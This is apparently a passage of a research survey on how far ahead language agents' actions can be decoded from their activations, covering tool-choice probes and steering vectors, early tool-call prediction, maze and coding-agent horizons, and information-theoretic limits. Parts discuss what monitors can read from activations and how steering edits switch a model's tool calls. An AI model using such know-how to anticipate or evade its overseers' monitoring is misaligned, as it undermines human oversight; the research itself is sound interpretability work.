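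Some choices of action can also be decoded early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode, before a model had written its first reasoning token, whether it would call a tool.

### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A probe's score depends on the probe and on how hard the target is, which makes it difficult to compare horizons between tasks. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used mutual information instead, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They trained a network to compress each block of activations into one of a limited number of codes. They then counted how often each code a from before the output appeared together with each code b from later in the text:

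I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

If the codes are unrelated, p(a, b) equals p(a)p(b), the logarithm is zero and so is the result.

How far ahead the models represented their text depended on the task. When a model had to find a path through a network of points, its activations before the output shared information with its activations well beyond the next token. On an artificial grammar, where local rules matter most, the shared information was concentrated near the next token. Training models to predict several tokens at once extended this range only slightly. In control experiments with simple data, probe scores varied with features of the target, such as its complexity, and did not reliably follow the true mutual information.

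However, this method doesn't give a horizon in tokens to compare with the others. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare their values only within the same setting, because the values depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards. Two sets of activations can also share information simply because both depend on the same prompt, and the researchers don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

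### Why the horizons differ so much

The short and long horizons are compatible because the decoders predict different things. Exact wording, like an exact sequence of actions, quickly becomes unpredictable. If a model had two equally good options for each token, there would be 256 possible versions of the next eight tokens, and no decoder could identify random choices the model had not yet made. But all 256 versions could be about the same subject, or end in the same rhyme if the text were a couplet, so a decoder that predicted only the subject or the rhyme would be right whichever version the model wrote.

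A question can completely determine its answer even when the answer is missing from the model's activations. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, which limits how many consecutive operations it can do before each token. Recalling a fact fits within that limit, which is why the answers to many MMLU questions can be decoded immediately. Counting through a long sequence of digits, as in Parity, doesn't seem to fit, so the model writes down the running count and reads it back at the next step. The activations don't contain the answer until the count is finished. The model keeps its unfinished work in readable text, unlike the Sokoban agent DRC, which keeps its unfinished plan in its memory.

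Someone monitoring a model can therefore learn more from its activations than from its text mainly when the question is easy for that model. When the answer depends on written steps, a careful reader can often find it in the text about as early as a probe can decode it from the activations.

How easy a question is depends on the size of the model. Boppana and colleagues gave the same MMLU questions to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and to smaller models trained to imitate it. In the full model, a probe could read the final answer near the start of the reasoning. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. A horizon measured on a small model may therefore underestimate the horizon of a larger one, which can answer the same question with fewer written steps.

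## How many steps ahead can tool-using language agents be decoded?

A language agent's next action can be thousands of tokens away, because the agent may reason at length before it calls a tool. Several studies try to predict something about that next action: whether the agent needs a tool, which tool it will call, or the exact text of the call. Two others test predictions several steps ahead, one in small mazes and one in real software projects.

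### Whether the agent needs a tool

Before a model generates anything, its activations indicate fairly well whether it can manage without a tool. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 18 kinds of task in which the model could always use a tool but did not always need one. The easy tasks included adding 20 and 20 or naming the capital of France. The hard ones included arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and questions about invented events, which no model could have seen in training.

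The researchers labeled each task by having the model answer it without tools. If the answer was wrong, they labeled the task as needing a tool. They then gave the model the task with tools available, recorded the activations of every layer at the last token of the prompt, and trained a linear probe on 900 tasks to predict the label. On 2,250 new tasks, the probe's AUC ranged from 0.89 for the smallest of six models to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B.

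Within each level of difficulty, the AUC was still between 0.83 and 0.96, so the probes did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. They may still have relied heavily on the kind of task. For example, a reader can guess from a request to multiply two twelve-digit numbers that a language model will need a calculator.

Needing a tool is also different from calling one. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, made 864 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which it could have solved without a tool. Even a probe that detected tool need perfectly would often mispredict this model's next action. Esakkiraja and colleagues trained their probe on whether the model went on to call a tool, so it comes closer to predicting the next action.

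The probe is useful because models' tool use doesn't always match their need for tools. Sun and colleagues used its prediction to write the first sentence of the model's response, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Across the six models, this cut tool calls by 38% on average and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Telling the models in the prompt that tools were expensive cut about as many calls but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

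### Which tool it will call

Tool choice is one of the few cases where researchers have both decoded an agent's next action and changed it. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each tool, they took two or three requests that call for it, recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, and averaged these activations into a "tool vector". To decode the model's tool choice on a new request, they found the tool vector closest in direction to the activation for that request.

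To switch the model from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

h ← h + α(v_b − v_a)

Here h is the residual stream, v_a and v_b are the tool vectors, and α was 0.7 in most experiments. A list of 15 tools gives 210 ordered pairs. In the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters, the edit made the model call the target tool in 56–78% of pairs. Without the edit, the models named the target in at most 1% of pairs, and adding random vectors of the same length switched no more than three pairs.

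Many of the failures occurred because four of the tools had names beginning with "get", such as get_weather and get_news. The edit at the last layer can change only the first token the model writes, so it can't turn one of these names into another. Of the 165 pairs it could switch, it switched 161 to 163 in each of the three best models.

At the last layer, the edit raises the score of a particular word. To test whether earlier layers hold anything more like a choice, the researchers removed the part of the edit that directly affects the scores of the 15 tool names. After this change, at most 2 of the 210 pairs still switched at the last layer, but 92–100% of the switches remained at the most effective middle layers of three models. The middle layers therefore represent something about which tool to use, as well as the next word, and the model uses that information.

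The horizon in these experiments was almost zero, though. The prompt already ended with the opening of a tool call, so the model wrote the tool's name next.

It is less clear how much the activations add to what an observer could work out from the request alone. On BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, a small text-comparison program given only the request picked the correct tool 81% of the time, compared with 53–74% for the tool vectors of three instruction-tuned models. The models' own calls were correct 90–95% of the time, so the vectors did not capture much of the information the models used.

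A better test uses conversations in τ-bench, where the agent acts as an airline's customer-service assistant. Just before the model named a tool, a linear probe predicted which one it would be with 61–89% accuracy across five models. Always guessing the most common tool would have scored at most 27–57%. The researchers then gave the tools meaningless names and trained a probe on one set of names. The probe worked equally well on another set, so it wasn't relying only on the spelling of the next word.

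Wu and colleagues compared the probes with shuffled labels and random numbers, but neither comparison shows how well someone following the conversation could have guessed the agent's choice of tool. For example, if a customer has just given a booking number, the agent will probably look up the booking. The probe's prediction also isn't a substitute for the model's own decision. When they replaced the model's choice of tool with the one the probe predicted from its activations on 20 airline tasks, the share of tasks completed changed by between −30 and +5 percentage points, depending on the model.

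A tool call includes both the tool's name and the arguments that determine what the tool does. The models seem to compose the arguments to fit the name. When the researchers switched the request "Translate hello to French" from a translation tool to a calculator, Gemma 3 4B called the calculator to evaluate "translate('hello', 'fr')". Just supplying the new name had a similar effect. A decoder can therefore predict the tool correctly before the model has determined the arguments.

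### Making the agent call early

Bai, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *SPORK*, predicted whole tool calls, including their arguments, without reading any activations. They aimed to save time by running the predicted call while the model was still reasoning. On three benchmarks, agents spent 16–37% of their running time waiting for tools.

The method works like this:

1. The model starts reasoning as usual.
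2. After its first token, the software makes a copy of the request and adds the opening of a tool call.
3. In the copy, the model has to complete the call immediately, without reasoning.
4. The original carries on reasoning and eventually makes its own call, which the software compares with the early one.

In one example, the early call contained the same web search that the model requested about 2,000 tokens later. Chung and colleagues similarly predicted what Sokoban agents would do by simulating them, but the simulation here leaves out the reasoning. The score therefore measures how often reasoning changes the call.

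For Qwen3-32B, the early call nearly always named the right tool on three of the five benchmarks: 99.6% of the time on HotpotQA, 99.2% on BFCL and 98.3% on GAIA, a set of research questions. It was right 83.7% of the time on BrowseComp, a test of web browsing, and 74.6% on tau2-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark.

Some of these predictions are very easy because the agent had few tools to choose from. It had one on HotpotQA and two on GAIA, while Tau2-bench had 30 across two subject areas. An accuracy of 74.6% with 30 tools may therefore be more impressive than 99.6% with one or two.

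Arguments are much harder to predict. The researchers took complete chains of thought from 118 GAIA questions, cut them off at six different points and forced the model to make a tool call at each point. The arguments exactly matched the final ones in 7.6% of cases at the start, 61.0% after 80% of the reasoning and 97.5% at the end. On GAIA the arguments are mostly things like search queries, which Qwen3-32B seems to work out as it writes, as it did with the digit-counting answers in the study by Xu and colleagues.

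Exact match is a strict test, because a search query with one different word counts as wrong. When the early call did not match exactly, it still typically shared its first 18 tokens with the real one. But some of those tokens must have been the tool's name and the fixed formatting around it.

The researchers also tested how well a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, could predict Qwen3-32B's calls. This is close to an observable baseline, since the small model sees the same text but has no access to the large model's activations. In this separate set of runs, the small model predicted the exact arguments 59.0% of the time on tau2-bench, compared with 79.2% when the large model predicted its own calls. The figures were 16.1% and 29.6% on HotpotQA, and 5.6% and 10.9% on GAIA, so the small model got more than half as many calls right as the large model on each benchmark. The gap probably overstates how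 much an observer loses by not seeing the activations, because the small model is also worse at the tasks.

This method forces a tool call, so it can't predict that an agent will not call a tool. It can also skip a step. When Qwen3.5-35B-A3B used its own tool-call format, the early call tended to name the tool for the end goal instead of the one needed next. Although 97% of the calls were valid, only 4.5% of the tool names were right. For example, an agent asked to change a flight might name the tool that changes bookings when it first has to look the booking up. Such a prediction could be right about a later step, but Bai and colleagues scored only the next call.

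The early call can be useful even if it isn't reliable. The software runs a predicted tool only if the model's confidence in the tool's name is high and the tool only reads information. If the real call is different, the software discards the result. On GAIA, this cut the 95th-percentile completion time per question from 131.9 to 108.1 seconds.

### Exact moves through a maze

Arghal and colleagues tried to decode several exact actions at once. Their agent, GPT-OSS-20B, received a map of a small maze as text and moved one square at a time, reasoning briefly before each move. The mazes ranged in size from 7×7 to 15×15 squares, and some had no walls while others were full of them.

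The decoder used the activations at three tokens, either just before the model began to reason or just after it finished, to predict up to ten moves. It predicted them all at once, because a decoder that predicts moves one by one can base later predictions on earlier ones, for instance by continuing in a straight line. The researchers trained it on 3,000 runs and tested it on 300.

Reasoning made the next move much easier to decode, raising accuracy from 41.5% before it to 66.5% after. The activations from after the reasoning were also better for predicting the first two, three or four moves together, but those from before it were better for five or more. Using the activations from before the reasoning, the decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of runs, the first six in 5.0% and the first seven in 3.8%.

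Distant moves are harder to predict from activations recorded after the model reasons than from those recorded before. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations away from the layout of the maze and towards the next move. Their map decoders support this, identifying about 75% of the squares correctly before the reasoning but 60% after it. In trial runs with parts of the maze hidden, the model's reasoning was almost entirely about the next step, which suggests that it mainly considers one move at a time.

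Accuracy falls differently over successive moves before and after the reasoning. After the reasoning, a decoder equally accurate on all five moves, with independent errors, would get all of them right 13% of the time. The actual figure was below 7.3%, so the later moves were harder to decode than the first. Before the reasoning, the same calculation gives 1.2%, but the decoder achieved 7.3%. Its successes must have been concentrated in certain mazes, perhaps those with short or straight routes. The average run was only 4.93 moves long, so five moves was often the whole route.

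The study's baseline of random guessing, about 0.1% for five moves, is very lenient. If the goal is somewhere below and to the right, every move on an open grid will be down or right. Someone who knew only that would guess five moves correctly with probability

0.5^5 ≈ 3.1%

Knowing the goal's position more precisely makes guesses even more accurate. If the goal is three squares to the right and two down, there are ten shortest routes, and picking one at random is right 10% of the time. That beats the decoder's 7.3% without any knowledge of the agent's plan. Walls complicate the calculation, but the decoder may have needed little more than the goal's approximate position, which the activations do contain. Even in the largest mazes, the map decoders' estimates of that position were off by less than two squares on average.

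An observer could also predict the agent's moves with a program that finds shortest routes. The mazes with the most walls have no loops, so each has only one shortest route, and the agent's moves followed it 66.6% of the time. The program would therefore predict the next move in these mazes about as well as the decoder did across all mazes.

Interventions did not reveal a plan either. The researchers copied activations between two versions of a 7×7 maze that had different best moves because the agent or the goal was in a different place. They tried three layers separately and four sets of tokens, including the ones the decoders had read. None of these 456 single-layer edits changed the agent's move. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but only at the tokens that described the maze or at the token just before the action. Replacing every layer at the maze tokens is much like showing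 the model the other maze, so it doesn't locate a stored route. In the tool-choice experiments, editing one layer was often enough to change the agent's choice, perhaps because the edit came immediately before the tool's name.

### A program 50 steps later

The longest horizon comes from the 22,714 coding runs that Silva and colleagues collected. Their two models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, could take up to 100 steps per run and made up to ten attempts at each task. Each time an agent edited the code, the researchers saved that version of the program and tested it for four properties:

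- well-formedness: the program parses or compiles
- full correctness: it passes all the benchmark's tests
- partial correctness: it fails fewer tests than at the start of the task
- regression: it fails a test that it passed at the start

They first trained probes to recognise these properties in the current program. For full correctness, the best AUC was 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2 and 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Results for partial correctness were similar, and regression was usually somewhat harder to decode. Probes for well-formedness performed close to chance on SWE-Bench-Verified but reached an AUC of 0.78 on SWE-Bench-Pro, where programs in several languages often failed to compile.

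The middle layers generally gave the clearest signal. For Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-Bench-Verified, the AUC for full correctness was 0.59 after the first layer, 0.73 after layer 21 and 0.65 after layer 40, the last. Recording only the last layer would have underestimated how much the model represents about its program.

The horizon curves fall steeply over the first 25 steps, where the probes for full correctness in Laguna-XS.2 lose about four-fifths of their advantage over chance on SWE-Bench-Verified and half on SWE-Bench-Pro.

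After that, the curves are almost flat, with the AUC falling by only another 0.03 on SWE-Bench-Verified and 0.05 on SWE-Bench-Pro between 25 and 50 steps. The study's reported horizon of 25 steps is therefore roughly where the fast decline ends, and the signal persists beyond it. Because the remaining signal hardly weakens over those further 25 steps, it may come from something that stays the same throughout a run, such as the difficulty of the task.

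These curves leave out every run shorter than 50 steps. To check whether this distorted the curves, the researchers repeated the analysis with a maximum of 15 steps, which let them keep 90–99% of the runs. The curves had the same shape over that range for both models.

These probes predict the outcome of the agent's edits. A probe with a 25-step horizon estimates only the probability that the program will have a certain property 25 steps later. It doesn't predict which file the agent will change, what it will write or which command it will run. Two different fixes would get the same label if both passed the tests. There may also be no new edit to predict, because the label carries over from one edit to the next.

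The coding probe predicts when a condition will hold, but not what the agent will do to bring it about, so an operator could not use it as a warning that an agent might delete a database. Its 50 steps also differ in meaning from the 50 steps in Sokoban, where the probe predicted a particular push without predicting its timing.

### Scores and baselines compared

The table summarizes the main results. The rows for tool need, tool names and arguments all concern the agent's current step, although thousands of tokens of reasoning may come before the call.

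| Study | What the method predicts | Horizon | Score | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Whether the model needs a tool | Current step, before the first token | AUC 0.89–0.96 | 0.50 |
| Wu and colleagues | Next tool, airline conversations | Current step, just before the name | 61–89% | At most 27–57% for the most common tool |
| Bai and colleagues | Tool name, GAIA | Current step, start of reasoning | 98.3% | Only two tools available |
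| Bai and colleagues | Tool name, tau2-bench | Current step, start of reasoning | 74.6% | 30 tools across two subject areas |
| Bai and colleagues | Exact arguments, GAIA | Current step, from start to end of reasoning | 7.6%, rising to 97.5% | Near 0% for random guessing |
| Arghal and colleagues | Next move, after reasoning | 1 move | 66.5% | 25% for random guessing |
| Arghal and colleagues | First five moves, before reasoning | 5 moves | 7.3% | 0.1% for random guessing, about 3% knowing two directions |
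| Silva and colleagues | Program passes all tests, SWE-Bench-Verified | 0, 25 and 50 steps | AUC 0.77, 0.55 and 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Silva and colleagues | Program passes all tests, SWE-Bench-Pro | 0, 25 and 50 steps | AUC 0.82, 0.65 and 0.60 | 0.50 |

The largest model in these studies has 70 billion parameters. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models settle on answers to questions earlier, and larger agents may likewise settle on a tool or its arguments earlier.

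None of these studies decodes an exact tool call more than one step ahead. The maze study comes closest, but its agent had only four possible actions, and the decoder was still wrong about the first five moves more than 90% of the time. A tool call can contain any search query or command. On GAIA, even the current call's arguments were mostly unpredictable when the model began to reason, and a call three steps later may depend on the results of the calls before it. The name of a later tool could be easier to decode, since agents often have only a few tools and use some of them much more than others. A fair test would need to compare the decoder with a predictor based on which tools usually follow which.

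## Why does prediction weaken with distance?

Suppose a coding agent has just read a bug report, and a decoder has to predict the command it will run ten steps later. At least five things can get in the way:

- The command may depend on something the agent hasn't seen yet, such as the output of a test it will run at step six.
- The agent picks its words partly at random, so it could run different commands from the same starting state.
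- It may have a plan now and drop it before step ten.
- It may not have worked out what to do that far ahead.
- Its activations may contain the answer in a form that the probe is too simple to read.

Improving the decoder solves only some of these problems. No decoder can recover a test result that doesn't exist yet or a random choice the agent hasn't made. If the probe is too simple, a more flexible one will do better. If the command already follows from the current situation but the agent hasn't computed it, someone could find it by finishing the computation, for instance by simulating the agent. A change of plan can come from new information or from more thinking, so it may or may not be predictable.

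### Information can be lost but not regained

Mutual information, which Ustaomeroglu and colleagues used to compare activations, makes this more precise. For a future action a, it is the uncertainty about a before reading the activations minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards:

I(h_t; a) = H(a) − H(a | h_t)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely actions have an entropy of 2 bits. If the activations rule out two of them, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

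The data processing inequality limits how mutual information can change. A photocopy of a photocopy can be as good as the first copy, but it can't contain more of the original. In general, if X affects Z only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

As *Quantum information theory* puts it, "once information has been lost, it is gone forever".

To apply this to an agent, let s_t be the joint state of the agent and its environment at step t. It includes everything that affects what happens next, such as the activations, the text so far and the files on the computer. If each joint state depends only on the one before it and some fresh randomness, the sequence is a Markov chain. The recorded activations h_t are part of s_t, and they can affect later states only through the states in between. Therefore

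I(h_t; s_(t+k+1)) ≤ I(h_t; s_(t+k))

The information that h_t provides about the joint state can't increase with distance, but it can stay the same. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (Polyanskiy and Wu, 2015) surveys stronger results that give a minimum rate of loss for particular kinds of chain. These results use a contraction coefficient, the largest share of the information that can survive one step. If the coefficient is 0.9 at every step, at most 35% of the information can remain after ten steps.

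Language agents may lose hardly any information in this sense. If the software keeps the whole transcript, rerunning the model on the old text would recover h_t almost exactly. The joint state 50 steps later therefore contains nearly everything about h_t, even if h_t is of little use for predicting the agent's action at that step. The inequality applies to the whole joint state, but a decoder predicts only part of it, so the shape of a horizon curve depends on which part it predicts.

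### An agent that sometimes replans

Imagine an agent with a plan that assigns one of four actions, picked at random, to every future step. Before each action, there is a 10% chance that the agent throws the plan away and makes a new one in the same way. A decoder that reads the current plan perfectly will be right about the action k steps ahead if the plan survives that long, which has probability 0.9^k. Otherwise it will still be right a quarter of the time by luck:

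accuracy = 0.9^k + (1 − 0.9^k)/4

Suppose the agent also has a destination, one of four rooms, and before each action it has a 1% chance of picking again at random from the four. The table shows how well someone with perfect knowledge of the agent's current state could predict each target.

| Steps ahead | The action at that step | Information about that action (out of 2 bits) | Every action up to that step | The destination at that step |
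|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 1.50 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 69% | 0.62 | 61% | 96% |
| 10 | 51% | 0.23 | 36% | 93% |
| 25 | 30% | 0.01 | 7% | 83% |

The decoder makes no reading errors here, so the whole decline comes from the agent changing its plan. Ten steps ahead, the decoder is still correct about twice as often as guessing, but it provides only about a ninth of the information needed to know the action for certain.

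Predicting the whole sequence is harder than predicting one action, but easier than it would be if the errors were independent. Multiplying the accuracies for the first five actions gives 32%, while the actual accuracy for all five together is 61%. The errors cluster because after one change of plan, all the later predictions become guesses. The destination is much easier to predict because it usually stays the same when the plan changes. If a target combined short-lived and lasting parts, accuracy would fall steeply with distance and then level off, much as it does for coding agents.

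This agent always has a plan for every future step, but a real agent may not. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) describes people as planning a few words ahead when they speak or write, carrying out that plan and then planning again. Someone who could read such a plan perfectly would predict the next few words correctly, but would have little more than the topic to help predict later ones.

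### When the distant future is easier to predict

Decoding accuracy can also rise with distance. Suppose an agent on an open grid has to reach a square two to the right and two down, and picks one of the six shortest routes at random. A decoder that recovers the destination but not the route can predict the agent's position after one move with 50% accuracy. Accuracy rises to 67% after two moves, because four of the six routes pass through the middle square. It falls back to 50% after three moves and reaches 100% after four.

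This is compatible with the data processing inequality because the joint state includes the destination from the beginning, even though the destination can't be inferred from the agent's position until the end.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found a similar pattern in small language models that they trained to find paths through a network of points. In the shorter version of the task, the model had to name two points between a fixed start and a fixed end. Before the output, its activations contained more information about the second point than the first. The second point has to connect to the end, which leaves fewer options, so the model may have worked backwards. In the artificial grammar, by contrast, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens.

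In *PonderPounce-WM*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) report that prediction improved at each longer distance they tested. In their robot controller, a language model processes camera images, instructions and past events, and a second network moves the arm. They added three tokens to the language model and trained them to predict how the camera's view would change over the next 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds. In simulated tabletop tasks, linear probes on these tokens explained 39%, 52% and 59% of the variance, respectively.

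The target in this case isn't an action. An image encoder converts each camera frame into a list of numbers, called visual features, and the probe predicts how these numbers will change. The score compares the probe with a baseline that predicts no change at all:

explained variance = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (baseline's squared error)

The scene usually changes little over half a second, so the baseline is hard to beat. It changes more over two seconds, so the score can rise even if the probe's errors grow. For example, if the average squared change were 1 at half a second and 3 at two seconds, the probe's squared error would roughly double, from 0.61 to 1.23, even though its score improved.

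The controller had a specially trained token for each horizon, but the rise also appeared in a version without these tokens, so they don't explain it. In that version, probes on a single internal state explained 10%, 25% and 35% of the variance at the same three distances. The rising curve therefore doesn't mean that the robot's movements become more predictable with time.

### What the agent hasn't seen yet

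Agents often become less certain when they receive new information. In *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization*, Dong, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities while it used tools. Entropy rose sharply in the first 10–50 tokens after each tool call, and rose more after search results than after Python output. The researchers attribute this difference to searches returning informative text, while Python mostly returns numbers.

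Entropy follows different patterns in other agents. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) found that good tool calls often come with a fall in entropy. In *AlphaDiana* (2026), the trend depended on the software around the model. With one program, average entropy was highest in runs with a single tool call and fell as the number of calls increased. With another, the entropy of unsuccessful runs peaked at about four calls.

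A tool call can make an agent more certain of its next action while making that action impossible to decode before the call. Suppose an agent looks up a company's phone number and then dials it. After the search, the entropy of its next action is close to zero because it only has to copy the number. Before the search, a decoder can't find the number in the agent's activations unless the model already knew it. We therefore can't use entropy after an observation to measure how much the observation shortens the prediction horizon. A more direct test would be to record the agent's state before the tool call, continue from that state with several plausible results, and check how often the next action changes.

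### Running the same agent twice

In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) kept new observations from causing variation between runs by giving agents ten simulated tools, such as an email search and a calendar, that always returned the same output for the same input. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times. Across repeated runs, the sequences of tool names had an average similarity score of 0.87, where 1 means identical, while the arguments averaged 0.69. The final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

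Arguments were much harder to predict when a request left several reasonable approaches open. For requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the score for arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for more specific tasks. How far ahead a decoder can predict may therefore depend on how the user phrases a request as well as on the agent.

When runs differed, the first difference came within the first two steps 60% of the time. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so there were few later steps at which a first difference could occur. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) tested clinical agents and found that the median first difference came at the first action in three of four test conditions.

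Repeated runs put a ceiling on any decoder's accuracy. If an agent in a particular state chooses among actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the best strategy is always to predict the likeliest action. Two runs from that state will choose the same action with probability

p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

If two runs from the same state take the same action 50% of the time, the most likely action has a probability between 50% and 71%. No decoder can predict the action from that state with accuracy above that probability, however well it reads the activations. Yagubyan's scores give credit for partial matches, so they can't be used to calculate this limit.

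A model may represent several options before it picks one. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues built path-finding problems with two correct routes and one decoy that didn't work. On short paths, the model's activations before the output shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct route the model did not take as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was about 1.5. A decoder might therefore identify both correct routes but not which one the model would follow.

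Whether an agent succeeds is often more consistent than how it goes about the task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified. One agent, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so its results were mixed on about 37% of tasks and consistent on the other 63%. All runs on a task start from the same prompt, so a decoder reading the agent's state before its first token could never be certain of the outcome on the mixed tasks. On the others, knowing the task may be nearly enough to predict the outcome.

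### When the present fixes the future

If an agent always takes the action it rates highest, and its environment responds predictably, then the next joint state follows entirely from the current one:

s_(t+1) = F(s_t)

Applying F k times gives the state k steps ahead. The joint state contains all the information needed to predict every later action, so the difficulty is in computing the prediction.

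A decoder can still fail because h_t is only part of the joint state and may not include, for example, the contents of a file the agent hasn't opened. Even if h_t includes everything that matters, the decoder has to replace k steps of work by the agent and its environment with one small calculation. The numbers 37 and 83 determine their product, 3,071, but a linear probe can't multiply them because it can only compute weighted sums. Once the agent has done the multiplication, a linear probe may read the answer easily. This is why the answer to Parity became decodable only after the model had finished counting, and why simulating Sokoban agents could work better than reading their plans.

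A probe's accuracy is a poor measure of how much information an internal state contains about a future action. Further computation can't add information about the action, but it can put that information in a form the probe can read. So scores based on probes can violate the data processing inequality, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn. If a probe's accuracy drops to chance ten steps ahead, the agent's tenth action may be random, or it may require more computation than the probe can do.

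Language agents are hard to make fully deterministic in practice. The usual method is to set the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. Bjarnason and colleagues found that this only delayed the differences between runs: for DeepSWE-preview, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how the computer groups requests, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny error can change which one the model picks.

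In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change part of the web framework Django. At temperature zero, two runs began with the same 93 tokens. One continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class", searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other continued with "Let me check the Django source code", searched a whole directory and succeeded. One pair of runs can't show whether the choice of words mattered, since the runs might have ended differently anyway. To find out, researchers need to restart the model many times from each point.

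### Uncertainty gathers at a few points

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) estimated how likely GPT-3.5 was to reach each possible final answer at every token of a response. They used 30 examples from each of seven tasks. For each example, the model first wrote one response. The researchers then went through it token by token. For every option to which the model gave at least a 5% probability, they had it complete the response 30 times and recorded the final answers.

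One question involved an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. Token 34 was "Mia", the start of a false statement that this actress was Mia Sara, and from then on the model almost always answered Mia Sara. If the token had been "Robin" instead, the likely answers would have been completely different. A decoder could not have reliably predicted the final answer before token 34, but could easily have done so immediately afterwards.

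The share of responses with at least one such sudden change ranged from 0% on a simple coin-flip puzzle to 63% on a task that involved joining the last letters of names, and was 43% on MMLU. Some changes happened at tokens that looked unimportant, such as an opening bracket.

Less likely tokens that would substantially change the likely outcome also matter, because the chance of sampling at least one grows over a long response. Depending on the task, the average chance of completing a response without sampling such a token was only 13–33%.

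With 30 samples, an estimated probability of 50% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so some apparent changes could be noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 samples per option. The probabilities became much smoother, staying flat or drifting slowly for long stretches and changing suddenly at only a few points. The study used two models with 8 billion parameters and fairly short responses, so it isn't clear whether the same pattern holds for agents that take dozens of steps.

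Forks can make a horizon curve decline smoothly even when prediction fails abruptly in each run. In the replanning example, the decoder's predictions are right until the agent changes its plan, and no better than guesses afterwards. The curve is smooth because the change comes at different steps in different runs. If real agents behave similarly, an average horizon of ten steps could combine some runs that are predictable for 30 steps with others predictable for only two.

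It would therefore help to know when several outcomes are still possible. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the probability of each final answer from Llama-3.2-3B's activations at a single token. On ten maths questions, the average error was 0.11, where 0 is a perfect match. Probes trained on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2-2B, as it read the same text had an error of 0.19, and always giving the most common answer a probability of 1 had an error of 0.85. Llama's activations seem to contain some information about its possible answers that isn't obvious from the text. However, the researchers trained and tested the probes on different tokens from the same responses, so the probes may not work as well on new questions.

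Zur and colleagues also tried to change the model's answer by steering its activations. On a question about the price of a book, steering towards the correct answer, a 3% profit, worked fairly often until the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and almost never after that. Throughout this response, steering tended to work better at points where the model was already more likely to give the correct answer.

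## Does the decoder read a plan or only the agent's situation?

Suppose a robot stands at one end of a corridor, and the only exit is 20 steps away at the other end. A decoder trained on the robot's activations predicts that it will still be walking towards the exit ten steps from now, and the prediction is always right. The robot may have planned the whole walk, or it may choose one step at a time and represent nothing beyond the next one. The decoder would be equally accurate in both cases, because it only has to detect that the robot is in the corridor, and it can learn from its training examples that robots there walk towards the exit.

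This problem is called the world-state confound. The world state (the facts about the task and surroundings at the moment of recording) influences both the activations and the later action, so a decoder can predict the action from the activations without reading a plan. Facts other than location can have this effect. If hard tasks usually end in failure, a decoder can predict failure by detecting that the task is hard. If agents tend to run tests late in a run, it can predict a test by detecting how far the run has got. In the fMRI studies, the previous button press was a similar possible confound.

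If a second exit is added and the robot starts halfway between the two, its choice of exit can't be predicted from its starting position. But its instructions may name an exit, so the decoder may be reading the instructions rather than a plan.

### What activations can add to the text

The activations of a language agent can't contain information about its future that is missing from its context, which is all the text the model has read and written so far, including its reasoning. The model computes the activations from the context with fixed weights, so the data processing inequality applies:

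I(h_t; a) ≤ I(context; a)

Random choices are no exception, because each token joins the context as soon as the model has picked it.

A brain recording can provide information that no outside observer had, because a neuroscientist can see the screen and the buttons a participant presses, but not the participant's memories or what they were thinking before the experiment. For a language agent, by contrast, the software keeps a complete transcript. Activations can still give an observer new information if the observer sees only part of the transcript, for example because a company hides the model's reasoning.

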